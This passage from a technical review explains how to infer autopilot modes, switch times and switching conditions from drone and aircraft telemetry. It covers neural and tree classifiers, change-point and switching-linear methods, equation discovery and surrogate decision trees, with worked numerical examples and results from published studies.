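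The network had five convolutional layers, with filters from 3 to 20 samples long. Together they covered 49 samples, or almost ten seconds. Two GRU layers followed, and the final layers calculated a probability for each of the 25 states at every sample. Training minimised a loss based on the overlap between predicted and true stretches of each state, which kept the common states from outweighing the rare ones.

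| Task | F1 of the network | F1 of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| State at each sample | 90.5% | 77.4% |
| State changes, within 1 second | 66.2% | 32.7% |
| State changes, within 3 seconds | 78.1% | 41.5% |
| State changes, within 5 seconds | 85.4% | 44.5% |

The best alternative for the states was a decision tree with a four-second window. The best linear classifier reached only 39.9 percent. The network detected changes to within one second with a recall of 79 percent and a precision of 57 percent, so 43 percent of the changes it reported were not within a second of a real one.

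The network's large lead in detecting state changes is partly because it was compared with change-point algorithms, which search for statistical shifts and use no labels. The network had trained on about 800 labelled flights. The decision trees had the same labels, but the paper doesn't report change-point scores for them. The network's 13-point lead over the trees in identifying states is therefore better evidence of its ability. Some of that lead may still come from the amount of data available, since the network had the whole flight and the trees never had more than four seconds at a time.

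The network missed some changes that came in quick succession, and the researchers suggest that it may have treated them as noise. Missing a state for two seconds affects only ten samples, so the score for states barely drops if that state usually lasts much longer. The score for state changes counts every missed change in full, but it does not show which states were involved. An engineer who cares about short modes, such as the jetliner's "Capture", should check the recall for those modes separately.

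*Deep State Inference* also tests what each kind of layer contributes. On a new random split of the flights, the full network scored 91.4 percent on states, compared with 86.4 percent without the convolutional layers and 78.4 percent without the recurrent layers. The researchers concluded that the recurrent layers matter more. But the order reversed when they enlarged both reduced networks to the size of the full one, as the convolutional network then scored 85.1 percent and the recurrent network 77.1 percent. The full network did best in every comparison of states, but the results do not show which kind of layer matters more.

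### A second autopilot and five labelled flights

The researchers repeated the study on Paparazzi, an open-source autopilot. It had no system tests, so they wrote a program that generated random but valid flight plans and ran 378 of them in a simulator. These flights were shorter than MicroPilot's, with a median of about seven minutes, but changed state 22 times on average.

With the settings that had worked for MicroPilot, the network scored 66.4 percent on states, slightly below the best decision tree's 69.0 percent. The researchers then tried 520 combinations of settings, such as the number of filters and the learning rate, and raised the score to either 82.2 or 84.4 percent, as the paper gives both figures. The lower one also appears in the earlier thesis, *Black-box Behavioral Model Inference for Autopilot Software Systems* (Mashhadi Ebrahim, 2020). For state changes, the tuned network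 scored 48 percent within one second and 94 percent within five, compared with 34 and 83 percent for the best change-point algorithms.

Transfer learning takes a network trained on one system and reuses it on another. The researchers retrained only the last two layers of the MicroPilot network, using five labelled Paparazzi flights. At 22 mode changes per flight, an expert has to mark about 110 changes.

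| Task (F1) | MicroPilot network retrained on 5 flights | New network trained on 5 flights | New network trained on about 265 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at each sample | 74.4% | 71.2% | 82.2% or 84.4% |
| State changes, within 1 second | 26.7% | 21.0% | 48.2% |
| State changes, within 5 seconds | 74.4% | 61.6% | 93.6% |

With 2 percent of the labels, transfer reached 90 percent of the full score on states, which is the result the paper emphasises. A new network trained on the same five flights reached 87 percent without transfer. The MicroPilot training helped more with the timing of state changes, where it added 13 points at a tolerance of five seconds.

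The two systems' telemetry was also unusually similar after preparation. The researchers had raised Paparazzi's reporting rate from 2 to 5 Hz and converted its units so that both autopilots supplied comparable signals in the same form. A frozen first layer needs inputs in that form, so an engineer whose telemetry contains different signals would have to retrain more of the network.

### What changes for an outside observer

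Half of the signals in the study were commands from the autopilot to its actuators. These commands are strong evidence of the mode because a mode is a rule that turns measurements into commands. Since the log contains both, the network can learn how the elevator responds to an altitude error. An observer who has only the aircraft's motion sees a command's effect after inertia and wind have obscured it. The elevator signal may be what distinguishes a mid-flight descent from an approach.

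The observer in the running example has three of the study's ten signals (heading, airspeed and, if the position includes it, altitude) and can estimate a fourth. In a level turn without sideslip, the bank angle $\phi$ follows from the speed $v$ and the turn radius $r$:

$$\tan\phi = \frac{v^2}{g\,r}.$$

An observer can estimate the bank angle from the drone's speed and turn radius, which give 27 degrees at 20 m/s and 80 m. The throttle is harder to recover, because a climb, a headwind and a loss of speed all affect how much power the drone needs. The paper reports no test without the actuator commands, so an outside observer can't realistically expect 90 percent. An engineer with access to a simulator can find the realistic figure by training the same classifier twice, once with all the signals and once with only those the observer will receive.

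The network also needs the complete log before it can label anything, and its designers expected it to have difficulty with irregular sampling. Both limitations make it hard to use live over a radio link that drops reports.

### Classifiers on real flights

Tarabay's thesis uses real test flights of Beta Technologies' Alia, an electric aircraft that can take off vertically. The data covered 43 flights and more than 200,000 seconds, with four signals at 1 Hz: altitude, airspeed, heading and the pilot's throttle setting for the rear propeller. The labels were phases such as taxi, climb and landing, so the task was easier than identifying an autopilot's internal states. The flights were irregular, with repeated approaches, and the sensors were still under development.

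He compared seven classifiers and kept the two that met his requirements. One was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The other was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes the log forwards and backwards.

| Measure | Gradient boosting | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.5% |
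| Recall for take-off | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Recall for landing | 83.3% | 71.6% |
| Predicted phase changes per actual change | 1.27 | 1.14 |

Accuracy hardly differs, and it is a poor measure here because take-off and landing made up only about 1 percent of one flight. Landing was harder to identify than take-off because Tarabay defined it as starting 50 feet above the ground, where the aircraft is still descending at a steady speed with little power. To avoid missing these phases, he labelled a sample as take-off or landing whenever the classifier gave that phase a probability of at least 20 percent, even if another phase was more likely. An engineer can do the same for any rare but important mode, though this produces more false reports.

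One error came from the labels. Tarabay had labelled any climb or descent slower than 100 feet per minute as cruise, and few of the training flights contained shallow climbs or descents. In use, the classifier labelled a long, shallow descent as cruise even though the aircraft lost a lot of altitude. Tarabay planned to lower the limit to 50 feet per minute for the next version.

He also added 46 simulated flights to the LSTM's training data, but accuracy fell by about 5 percent and landing recall by 17 percent. The simulated flights contained no landings, which made landings rarer in the training data, and they were probably too simple to represent test flying. A classifier trained on a simulator may therefore do poorly on real logs. Simulation may work better in space, where there are no gusts or pilots. *GURU* (2026) describes a network trained entirely on simulated records that sorts satellite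 manoeuvres into three classes, with precision and recall of at least 95 percent for each.

Other comparisons also found that decision trees and neural networks performed similarly. In a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Telemetry Data Mining For Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Yu (2022) reports that neural networks classified the flight phases of uncrewed aircraft with over 90 percent accuracy. CART decision trees also performed well, but C5.0 decision trees were less suitable.

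### Signals anyone can receive

ADS-B reports contain no commands from the cockpit or autopilot, so they are a fairer test of what an outside observer can achieve. Fustagueras and Waltert used them to decide whether a stretch of flight near an airfield was a training circuit. A convolutional network was right 99.15 percent of the time, and two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), did about as well. The whole system still recorded only 438 of the airfield's 648 flights, mainly because of the gaps in the ADS-B archive described earlier, so a better classifier would have made little difference.

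Kiefer and Alemany (2026) tested transfer between real aircraft in *Cross-Aircraft Flight Phase Classification Using ADS-B Data and Transfer Learning*. They trained a network on flights of the Diamond DA-20, a light propeller trainer, and applied it to the much faster Texan T-6, first unchanged and then after retraining on a few labelled T-6 flights. Transfer significantly improved accuracy for flight phases with little data. They used unsupervised learning to produce the labels, so the scores may partly measure agreement with that method.

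A drone that doesn't broadcast its position may still emit radio signals, for example on its control link. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of drone detection methods, describes networks that infer a drone's presence, type and flight mode from these signals. One later system sorted the recorded signals into ten classes with 99 percent accuracy. The signals depend on the drone's radio equipment, so a classifier trained on a few drone models would probably need new labelled recordings for others.

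### Pretrained time-series models

Several groups have released networks pretrained on large collections of unlabelled time series. Such a network turns a new series into a list of features, and the engineer trains only a small classifier on those features. In principle, this could reduce the number of labelled flights needed.

The benefit of pretraining seems modest so far. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly initialized copies of the same networks. Across a standard archive of classification tasks, pretraining raised accuracy by 2.58 percentage points on average but lowered it in 53 of 183 comparisons. On the 24 tasks that every method completed, the best pretrained model averaged 73.1 percent accuracy, while ROCKET, which applies random convolutional filters and needs no pretraining,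 averaged 75.4 percent. The study kept the pretrained weights fixed, so adjusting them to each task might have given better results.

Many of these models also process each signal separately, which is a disadvantage for mode inference. Distinguishing heading hold from track hold, for example, requires comparing how heading and track change. In *Pneuma* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 71,451 airline flights, models did consistently better when they processed the signals together. The benchmark tests forecasting and the detection of faults in the air supply system, but not the identification of flight phase or mode. Even strong models had difficulty with subtle signs of a fault.

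### Choosing between a tree and a network

Gradient boosting on summaries of several window lengths is a sensible first choice. It needs less tuning than a network, and engineers can apply their knowledge by choosing the summaries. In the MicroPilot study, single decision trees given raw windows of up to four seconds scored 13 points lower than the network. Tarabay's boosted trees, which used summaries of windows up to a minute long, matched a recurrent network. The two studies differ in too many ways to prove that the summaries explain the better result, but summaries take little effort to try before building a network.

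A network is worth the extra work when the mode depends on events too far back to fit in any practical window, or when nobody knows which summaries to calculate. For example, a drone's descent at the end of a return home may look the same as a descent at the end of a route. The turn that started the return may have happened ten minutes earlier, but a recurrent layer can in principle retain information about it. The engineer should have hundreds of labelled flights, or a network already trained on a similar vehicle, and time to search for good settings, because the Paparazzi network did worse than a tree without that search.

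Comparing two classifiers' recall for each mode is more useful than comparing their overall accuracy. Tarabay chose gradient boosting over an LSTM because it found more of the landings and was easier to explain, although it reported more false phase changes. He could remove many of those afterwards by merging very short phases with their neighbours, but no similar step would have recovered the landings that the LSTM missed.

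## Finding modes when no list or labels exist

An investigator with the log of an unfamiliar drone may have no list of its modes, no labelled flights and no equations for how it behaves in each mode. They then have to work out when the behaviour changes, which stretches of the log belong together and what to call each group.

Suppose the drone flies straight, circles and flies straight again. Finding the two times when its behaviour changes is called change-point detection. Recognising that the first and last stretches are the same kind of flight is a separate task, which *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls state detection. Both tasks produce only numbered groups, so a person has to name them.

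### Change points and the penalty

A change point is a time at which the statistical behaviour of the signals changes. Many methods choose the change points that minimise

$$\sum_{j} C(\text{segment } j) + \beta m,$$

where the cost $C$ measures how badly a simple model fits a segment, $m$ is the number of changes and $\beta$ is a penalty for each change. Without the penalty, the cheapest answer would make every sample its own segment.

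Suppose the first 20 of 40 turn-rate samples are 0 and the last 20 are 3 degrees a second. The cost of a segment is the sum of squared differences from its mean. If all the samples form one segment, the mean is 1.5 and each sample differs from it by 1.5, so the cost is 40 × 1.5², or 90. If they are split into two segments where the rate changes, the cost is 0 plus one penalty. The method therefore accepts the split when the penalty is below 90.

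The penalty also limits how short a manoeuvre the method can detect. At five samples a second, a two-second turn in the middle of a long straight flight also adds about 90 to the cost, but separating it takes two changes, so the penalty has to be below 45. For a one-second turn, it has to be below 22.5.

With noisy data, every split reduces the fitting error a little, because two means fit the noise better than one. The penalty has to exceed these small reductions. A common starting point is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which bases the penalty on the noise and the length of the log. For a change in mean, one version is $2\sigma^2 \ln n$, which gives 7.4 for $n = 40$ samples with noise of $\sigma = 1$ degree a second. The best penalty is often much higher. Chavelli and colleagues found that most of the penalised methods they tested did best near eight times the BIC penalty.

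The cost function also has to suit the kind of change. One based on the mean misses a change in scatter. It also splits a turn into a series of short segments when applied to heading, because heading changes throughout the turn. Using turn rate instead avoids this problem, because turn rate stays constant in a steady turn.

Forty samples can be divided into segments in about 550 billion ways, but a program does not have to try them all. If the last change comes after sample $s$, the best division of the first $t$ samples consists of the best division of the first $s$ and one more segment:

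$$F(t) = \min_{s<t}\,\bigl[F(s) + C(s{+}1,\dots,t) + \beta\bigr].$$

*Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced a faster version called PELT. It discards values of $s$ that can no longer be the last change and still finds the exact minimum.

### How well the methods work

Chavelli and colleagues compared 26 change-point detection algorithms on 592 recordings, more than half of them of human activity and many of the rest from industrial equipment. They scored each algorithm from 0 to 1 by how well the segments it detected overlapped the true ones. PELT scored 0.69 and typically took 0.65 seconds per recording. The best method, ClaSP, scored 0.70 but took about 18 seconds. ClaSP did best on single signals with few changes, which is unlike most vehicle telemetry.

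These scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's settings using the correct answers. With the worst settings they tried, several methods, including PELT, did worse than a method that allows only one change. An engineer without labels cannot tune the penalty this way, so the low scores of change-point methods on the autopilot logs in *Deep State Inference* are less surprising.

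State detection was harder. The best method, CLaP, groups the segments found by ClaSP. It scored 0.63 on a separate scale for states, and 0.71 when given the correct number of states. The other methods that did not need this number scored between 0.48 and 0.51. Good change points usually led to good groups, but less reliably when many states recurred. On recordings of a pump with more than 40 states, the score for states was typically 0.18 lower than the score for change points.

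### Hidden Markov and switching linear models

A hidden Markov model finds the changes and the groups together. Each hidden state has its own distribution of readings, and a transition matrix describes the switches, as in a bank of filters. The standard fitting procedure, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts from a guess at the distributions and the matrix. It calculates the probability of each state at each moment, uses these probabilities as weights to re-estimate the distributions and the matrix, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most likely sequence of states.

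*From Random Walks to Thermal Rides* (2026) used a model with three states to divide soaring flights into climbing, searching for rising air and moving on. The model assumes that successive readings are independent once the state is known. This was approximately true for readings 30 seconds apart, an interval short enough to detect phases lasting minutes, but it would not be true for a drone that reports five times a second.

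A switching linear system drops this assumption by giving each mode an equation that links one reading to the next:

$$x_{k+1} = A_i x_k + b_i + w_k.$$

Grouping telemetry by the linear equation that fits it produces groups closer to modes in the sense of control rules. In altitude hold, a drone far below its target climbs fast, and one at its target flies level. A hidden Markov model based on climb rate would probably put these in two states, but one linear equation fits both because the climb rate is proportional to the distance from the target.

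If the modes at each moment were known, fitting the equations would be ordinary regression. If the equations were known, a bank of filters could identify the modes. When neither is known, the usual approach is to alternate between the two steps. The following six readings come from a drone that first holds an altitude and then descends at 2 m/s:

| | Hold | Hold | Hold | Descent | Descent | Descent |
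|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height below target (m) | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Climb rate (m/s) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The alternation needs a first guess. *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025) suggests clustering the velocities and fitting an equation to each cluster. Here, clustering by climb rate puts 4 and 2 in one group and the other four readings in the second, which leaves the third reading in the wrong group. If one rule makes the climb rate proportional to the height below the target and the other keeps it constant, fitting them gives 0.5 times the height for the first group and a constant −1.5 m/s for the second. The third reading fits the first rule exactly, so it moves to the first group. Refitting gives 0.5 and −2 m/s, and nothing changes after that.

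An observer who does not know the target altitude has to estimate it too. With noise and more modes, a poor first guess can leave the alternation stuck on a wrong answer.

### Recovering the modes of a DragonFly drone

*Inference Methods for Autonomous Stochastic Linear Hybrid Systems*, by Balakrishnan, Hwang and colleagues, presents a method based on this alternation. The method uses only a series of measurements to estimate each mode's equations and noise levels, the switch times, the transition probabilities and the number of modes.

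In the first step, the program keeps the equations fixed and finds the best division into segments. Let $L_n(t)$ be the highest likelihood of the first $t$ readings when they form $n$ segments. If the last segment starts at reading $b$ in mode $i$, and the segment before it was in mode $l$, then

$$L_n(t) = \max_{i,\,b}\; L_{n-1}(b-1)\; M_{li}\; L(y_b,\dots,y_t \mid i),$$

where $M_{li}$ is the probability of a switch from $l$ to $i$. The last factor comes from the residuals of a Kalman filter for mode $i$. Every segment must be at least as long as a minimum dwell time, which prevents the program from explaining each gust with a brief mode. With three modes and 100 readings there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible mode sequences, but this calculation needs only on the order of three million steps.

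In the second step, the program keeps the segments fixed and refits each mode's equations and noise levels. It then returns to the first step. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The method therefore converges, but possibly to a solution that is better only than its close neighbours.

The first test of the method used simulated data from three modes, which multiplied a single quantity by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.1 at each step, with noise added. The method found all three switches at the correct times, 39, 56 and 79 seconds, and estimated the multipliers as 0.50, 1.06 and 1.10. Its noise estimates were less accurate, with errors of up to about 55 percent.

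The real data came from a flight of two DragonFly drones at Stanford University, in which one drone had to avoid the other, which strayed into its path. Given only horizontal positions and velocities, the method divided the first drone's flight into four segments with three modes. It placed the switches at 9, 20 and 39 seconds. The commands to change mode came at 21 and 39 seconds, so two of the three switches were within a second of a command.

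Balakrishnan and colleagues interpret the switch at 9 seconds as the moment when the drone stopped manoeuvring towards its approach line and began to follow it. The autopilot may have changed modes by itself, as the jetliner's did when it switched to "Capture", or it may have followed one rule throughout, with the drone's motion changing once it reached the line. The paper gives no command or mode flag that would settle this.

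The four segments also correspond to four activities: reaching the approach line, following it, avoiding the other drone and flying under a human pilot. There are only three modes, so at least two of these activities must share one. The equations describe how the drone moved, and similar motion can have different causes.

### How many modes there are

Adding a mode almost always improves the fit, so the fit alone cannot show how many modes a vehicle has. Balakrishnan and colleagues start with one mode fitted to the first few readings. For every later reading, each mode's filter predicts a range of likely values. If the reading falls outside all these ranges, the program adds a mode.

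This should find the correct number of modes if they are distinguishable, but noise can still cause errors. If the range extends three standard deviations either way and the errors are normal, about one reading in 370 falls outside it by chance. A ten-minute flight with 3,000 readings could therefore produce about eight false alarms. Later rounds may leave some of the resulting extra modes without segments, but requiring several unusual readings in a row is safer.

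Another approach uses a prior that allows any number of modes but favours explanations with few. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2010) applied such a prior, the hierarchical Dirichlet process, to switching linear systems and added a "sticky" term that raises the probability of staying in the current mode. In a simulation with three modes in *Probabilistic Trajectory Segmentation* (2018), the method with the sticky term correctly found that three were enough, but without the term the estimated mode switched back and forth rapidly.

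A method can also find too many modes because its equations are too simple. Fitting one curved response may take several linear pieces, and each piece then looks like a separate mode. A method finds too few when a mode is rare, lasts less than the minimum dwell time or can't be distinguished from another mode in the signals. In the benchmark of Chavelli and colleagues, two methods that group short windows mostly made the first kind of error, splitting true segments. Two methods that model the sequence of states more often missed segments entirely.

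A practical way to choose the number of modes is to fit the model with two, then three, and so on, and compare how well each version predicts flights it was not fitted to. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) chose the number of states this way for racing-car data in *Interpretable time series analysis with Gumbel dynamics*. An extra mode that improves predictions only for the flights used in fitting probably describes noise.

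### Learning readable equations for each mode

Recent methods can recover equations that an engineer can read. They start with a list of possible terms, such as a constant, the speed and the speed squared, and penalise every term they use, so that most drop out.

Liu, Magliacane and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Equation Discovery in Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, learn the modes and their equations together in a method called AMORE. It also tracks how long each mode has lasted, which reduces false switches. In one test, a simulated mass on a spring hopped on the ground. AMORE found two modes with the accelerations

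$$\dot v = 11.03 - 10.08\,l \quad\text{and}\quad \dot v = -1,$$

where $l$ is the position of the mass. The first is a compressed spring and the second is free fall, in units where gravity equals 1. Both were nearly identical to the true equations.

| Data | Correct mode, AMORE | Correct mode, Hybrid-SINDy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated hopping mass | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Simulated epidemic, with school terms and holidays | 73.1% | 53.8% |
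| Simulated colliding particles | 74.1% | 41.4% |
| Salsa dancers filmed on video | 58.3% | 32.5% |

The last two rows use a version of AMORE that also models interactions between objects. Hybrid-SINDy, an earlier method, fits a separate equation around every time point, so Liu and colleagues had to merge its equations into modes themselves, which may partly explain its low score. AMORE's accuracy fell to 58.3 percent on the dancers, the only real recordings in the table, and recordings of real flights may resemble those more than the hopping mass data.

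The user must give AMORE a maximum number of modes, but it does not have to use them all. On the hopping mass, which has two modes, the results were almost the same with a maximum of 3, 5 or 10. An engineer can therefore set a high maximum, though Liu and colleagues tested this only on their easiest data.

*Learning Hybrid Dynamics via Convex Optimizations* (Iwasaki, Teng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same alternation as the altitude example but solves each step as a convex problem, which has no false minima, though the combined procedure can still get stuck. The method also estimates the boundary at which the mode switches. On two simulated oscillators, it assigned 99.95 and 99.82 percent of test points to the correct mode. In the first, only the damping changed, from 0.1 to 0.5, as the oscillator crossed its centre. The researchers fixed the number of modes in advance and gave the method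 the full state and its rate of change, which a drone's log rarely contains.

Fitting equations can separate groups that clustering the readings cannot. *MODE* (Quiblier, Friedman and Ricci, 2025) tested this on mixed data from two versions of the same simulated system, which occupied the same range of values. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups, its method averaged 0.97 over three such systems, while spectral clustering, a standard method, averaged 0.34. All methods received the correct number of groups. The work was designed for cell biology, but two autopilot modes can overlap in the same way when the drone flies at the same speeds and altitudes in both.

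### Predicting motion without identifying modes

Identifying modes may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict where the vehicle will go. *CHyLL* (Teng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learns the overall motion of a hybrid system without dividing it into segments. Its main example is a bouncing ball, whose velocity reverses abruptly at each bounce. A neural network maps the ball's state into a higher-dimensional space where the states just before and just after a bounce lie close together. The motion there is continuous, so a second network can learn it more easily.

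CHyLL was trained on 800 simulated trajectories of each of three simple systems and tested on 200 more. Its mean squared error for the ball was 0.27, compared with 0.33 for the best alternative. On a system whose state jumps from one edge of a square to the opposite edge, its error was 0.017 and the best alternative's was 0.082. The work did not cover sensor noise or unmeasured quantities.

CHyLL outputs a predicted path, without a list of modes or switch times. It also addresses a different kind of change from most mode switches in a vehicle. When a drone switches from following a route to returning home, the rule it follows changes, but its position and speed do not jump. Two drones with the same position, heading and speed can therefore have different futures, and a model that receives only those three quantities can't predict both.

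*Revealing dynamics of non-autonomous complex systems from data* (2026) also works without modes, but it produces equations. It fitted a single set of time-varying equations to 276 positions of a simulated quadcopter avoiding obstacles over about nine seconds of flight. The equations followed the flight accurately, so describing it evidently didn't require a separate mode for each manoeuvre.

### When a segment is not a mode

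The main objection to all these methods is that a statistical segment may not be a mode. Wind, a new payload or rising terrain can change how a vehicle moves while its control rules stay the same. In *ARCADE* (2025), for example, the dynamics of a real quadrotor with a payload swinging from a cable changed both gradually and abruptly during flight. A change-point method could report such an abrupt change in the same way as a mode switch. Some researchers even use "mode" to refer to the surroundings. In *Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (2025), a quadrotor's modes are regions of space with different disturbances.

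One mode can also look different at different speeds. When the example drone circles at 20 m/s, it turns at 14.3 degrees a second. If it slows to 15 m/s on the same circle, the turn rate falls to 10.7. Treating twenty samples at each rate as one segment gives a total squared error of 128, compared with 90 for the start of the gentle turn above. Any penalty low enough to detect that turn would therefore also split the circle in two.

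A model can fit the data closely and still misidentify the system's state. Wang and colleagues compared eight models on a simulated racetrack with gradual, partly random changes between four states. All eight reproduced the training data almost perfectly, but they identified the correct state only 32 to 70 percent of the time.

The choice of signals also affects what the groups mean. When Wang and colleagues used the positions of Formula 1 cars, they treated each of the Shanghai track's 16 corners as a separate state, even where the cars manoeuvred in similar ways. When they used velocities from 23 tracks, the model grouped similar motions wherever they occurred. Grouping a drone's telemetry by latitude and longitude would likewise tend to identify places, while grouping it by turn rate, climb rate and airspeed is more likely to identify behaviours that can recur anywhere.

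An engineer can answer the objection by testing whether each segment follows the controller or something else. The easiest test is to compare the boundaries with commands, as in the DragonFly flight. Other measurements of the same motion are weaker evidence. *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection* (2025) found a change at 1,028 seconds in a real flight of 30 drones, and separate measures of how the swarm moved changed most at about 1,037 seconds. The close timing supports a real change in the motion but does not show what caused it.

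Repeating the flight with different wind or payload helps to separate these causes. A boundary probably comes from the controller if it always follows the same command, but probably not if it appears only on windy days. If repeated flights are impossible, the engineer can check whether the estimated wind changed at the boundary. The engineer can also model both causes at once. *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior* (2025) discusses models with several hidden sequences, which can separate a driver's behaviour from outside influences. For a drone, one sequence could represent the mode and another the wind.

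The most direct test is to disturb the vehicle deliberately and see how it reacts. Suppose the log contains a group of turns at 14.3 degrees a second, and the operator slows the drone from 20 to 15 m/s during one of them. If the controller holds the radius, the turn rate falls to 10.7 degrees a second. If it holds the bank angle, the turn rate rises to 19.1. The same test shows that the fast and slow parts of a circle belong to one mode, since a single fixed-radius rule explains both. The DragonFly study compared its mode switches with commands but reports no repeated flights or deliberate disturbances, so its modes remain partly untested.

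### Naming the groups

Names for the modes should come after these tests. Until then, a description such as "turns left at about 14 degrees a second" is safer than "circling", which implies an unconfirmed rule. "Circling" is justified once a test shows that the drone holds a fixed radius around a point.

A recorded mode flag can help with naming even if it is coarse. The ArduPilot logs in *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) contain only three mode names, "Stabilise", "Auto" and "RTL" (return to launch), and the paper uses other log entries to divide each mission into five finer phases. An engineer who finds several groups within "Auto" could similarly add the inferred behaviour to the recorded mode, for example "Auto, climbing", so that later readers can see which part of the name came from the vehicle.

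## Recovering the conditions under which the system changes mode

A sequence of named modes describes one flight. It may show that a drone followed its route for 23 minutes and then returned home, but an operator planning the next flight needs to know what triggered the return. If the drone returns home whenever its battery falls below 30 percent, for example, the operator can use that rule to predict what it will do next time.

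The condition under which a system switches from one mode to another is called a guard. An engineer who can't read the guards in the code can estimate them with a surrogate model, a simple model trained to reproduce a more complex system's choices so that people can understand and explain those choices. Most methods for estimating guards require data on which mode was active at each moment, either from the log or from an earlier inference.

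### Finding a threshold with a decision tree

Suppose several flights of the example drone gave these eight readings:

| Battery (%) | 90 | 70 | 55 | 40 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from home (km) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Mode | Route | Route | Route | Route | Route | Return | Return | Return |

A decision tree looks for the threshold that best separates the modes. The standard CART algorithm usually measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

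$$G = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of readings in mode $i$. All eight readings together have an impurity of 1 − (5/8)² − (3/8)², or 0.47. The algorithm tries every threshold on every quantity and averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. The best split on distance only lowers the impurity to 0.43. A split on battery level between 34 and 28 percent lowers it to zero, so the tree places its threshold halfway, at 31 percent.

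An engineer can now explain that the drone is returning at 28 percent battery because its charge is below 31 percent. To answer a what-if question, the engineer changes a value and follows the tree again. With 40 percent left, the drone would have stayed on its route. A different distance would not have changed the result, because the tree does not use distance.

Any limit between 28 and 34 percent would fit the table as well as 31 percent does. Readings taken just before and after each switch narrow the range.

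### What the guards of real autopilots look like

Real guards are often more complicated than a single threshold. According to ArduPilot's *Battery Failsafe*, the autopilot reacts when the voltage stays below a limit, 10.5 V by default, for more than 10 seconds, or when the remaining capacity falls below a separate limit. A tree that receives only the latest voltage reading cannot distinguish a brief dip during a climb from a drop that lasts more than 10 seconds. The engineer can fix this by adding the highest voltage of the last 10 seconds as a feature, which reduces the voltage guard to a single threshold.

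PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes an optional guard under which the drone returns home when its remaining flight time drops to the time it needs to get there plus a safety margin. Suppose a full battery lasts 2,000 seconds at 20 m/s. In still air and without the margin, the drone would turn back at 10 percent battery if it were 4 km from home, but at 30 percent if it were 12 km away. A decision tree that splits on battery and distance separately needs many small steps to approximate this sloping boundary. If the engineer adds remaining flight time minus time to get home as a feature, one split is enough.

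The condition that starts a mode may also differ from the one that keeps it active. PX4 does not cancel this return if the estimate improves on the way back. A battery that fell to 10.4 V in a climb may recover to 10.9 V on an easy flight home. A decision tree trained on every reading would then associate "return" with voltages that never trigger it. It is safer to train only on readings taken while the drone is still on its route and to label each one by whether the drone switches mode next.

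The visible return can also begin later than its trigger. For most failsafes, PX4 first holds the vehicle in place for a set time so the user can intervene, and a fixed-wing drone circles while it waits. An observer should therefore look for the trigger before the circling starts.

### Surrogate trees for marine vehicles

Marine vehicles often choose among several behaviours without explaining the choice to their operators. For example, an underwater vehicle may interrupt a transit and surface to get a satellite position, and an inexperienced operator might not know why. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a decision tree on the vehicle's own data to recover the reasons. Candidate inputs included battery, location, velocity, exclusion zones and objectives. Each split in the tree is a condition for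 activating a behaviour, and each end point is a behaviour.

As the vehicle runs, the program finds the path through the tree that best matches the incoming data. It stores the behaviour and its cause with a timestamp, for example "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found", and a language generator turns this record into a sentence. Gavriilidis and colleagues tested the method in a simulated obstacle field. They found that the trees captured the main switches correctly, but gave no accuracy figures.

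In the follow-up study, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour* (2023), Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues worked with SeeByte, which makes autonomy software for marine vehicles. They interviewed one of the company's experts and drew a decision tree from the answers. They then simulated ten missions, averaging 22.5 minutes, in which two surface vehicles worked together on the Charles River in Boston. One carried out the objectives while the other looked for obstacles and reported them.

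The simulations produced 5,056 samples, each with five features: whether a plan was ready, the current objective, the type of progress, whether the objective was still the same, and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. A classifier had to use these features to predict one of six behaviours: wait, transit, survey, hold position, replanned transit or avoid obstacle.

| Classifier | Accuracy in simulation | Training time |
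|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 148 s |
| Decision tree | 89.8% | 25 s |
| Support vector machine | 88.5% | 15 s |
| Naive Bayes | 82.5% | 0.1 s |
| Nearest neighbours | 66.6% | 5 s |

The researchers chose the tree, which they limited to 15 end points, because it was as accurate as the network and easier to read.

Many of the classifier's errors were confusions between transit, survey and hold position. The progress variable did not always match the behaviour, and the researchers suspected that their data lacked one of the software's internal states. They gave the same explanation for another error, in which the vehicle found an obstacle and began to replan but still carried out its objective. The table supports this view, because the tree and the neural network reach almost the same accuracy. Both have probably extracted what the five features contain, so a better classifier would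 not help much.

In a trial with real vehicles on the Charles River, the tree classified 99 percent of 1,331 samples correctly. It only confused survey with transit, again probably because the progress variable did not fully mark the change. However, for practical reasons, the vehicles never had to hold position in the trial, and holding position was one of the behaviours the tree had confused in simulation. The trial therefore shows that the method works on real vehicles, but not that it is more accurate on them than in simulation.

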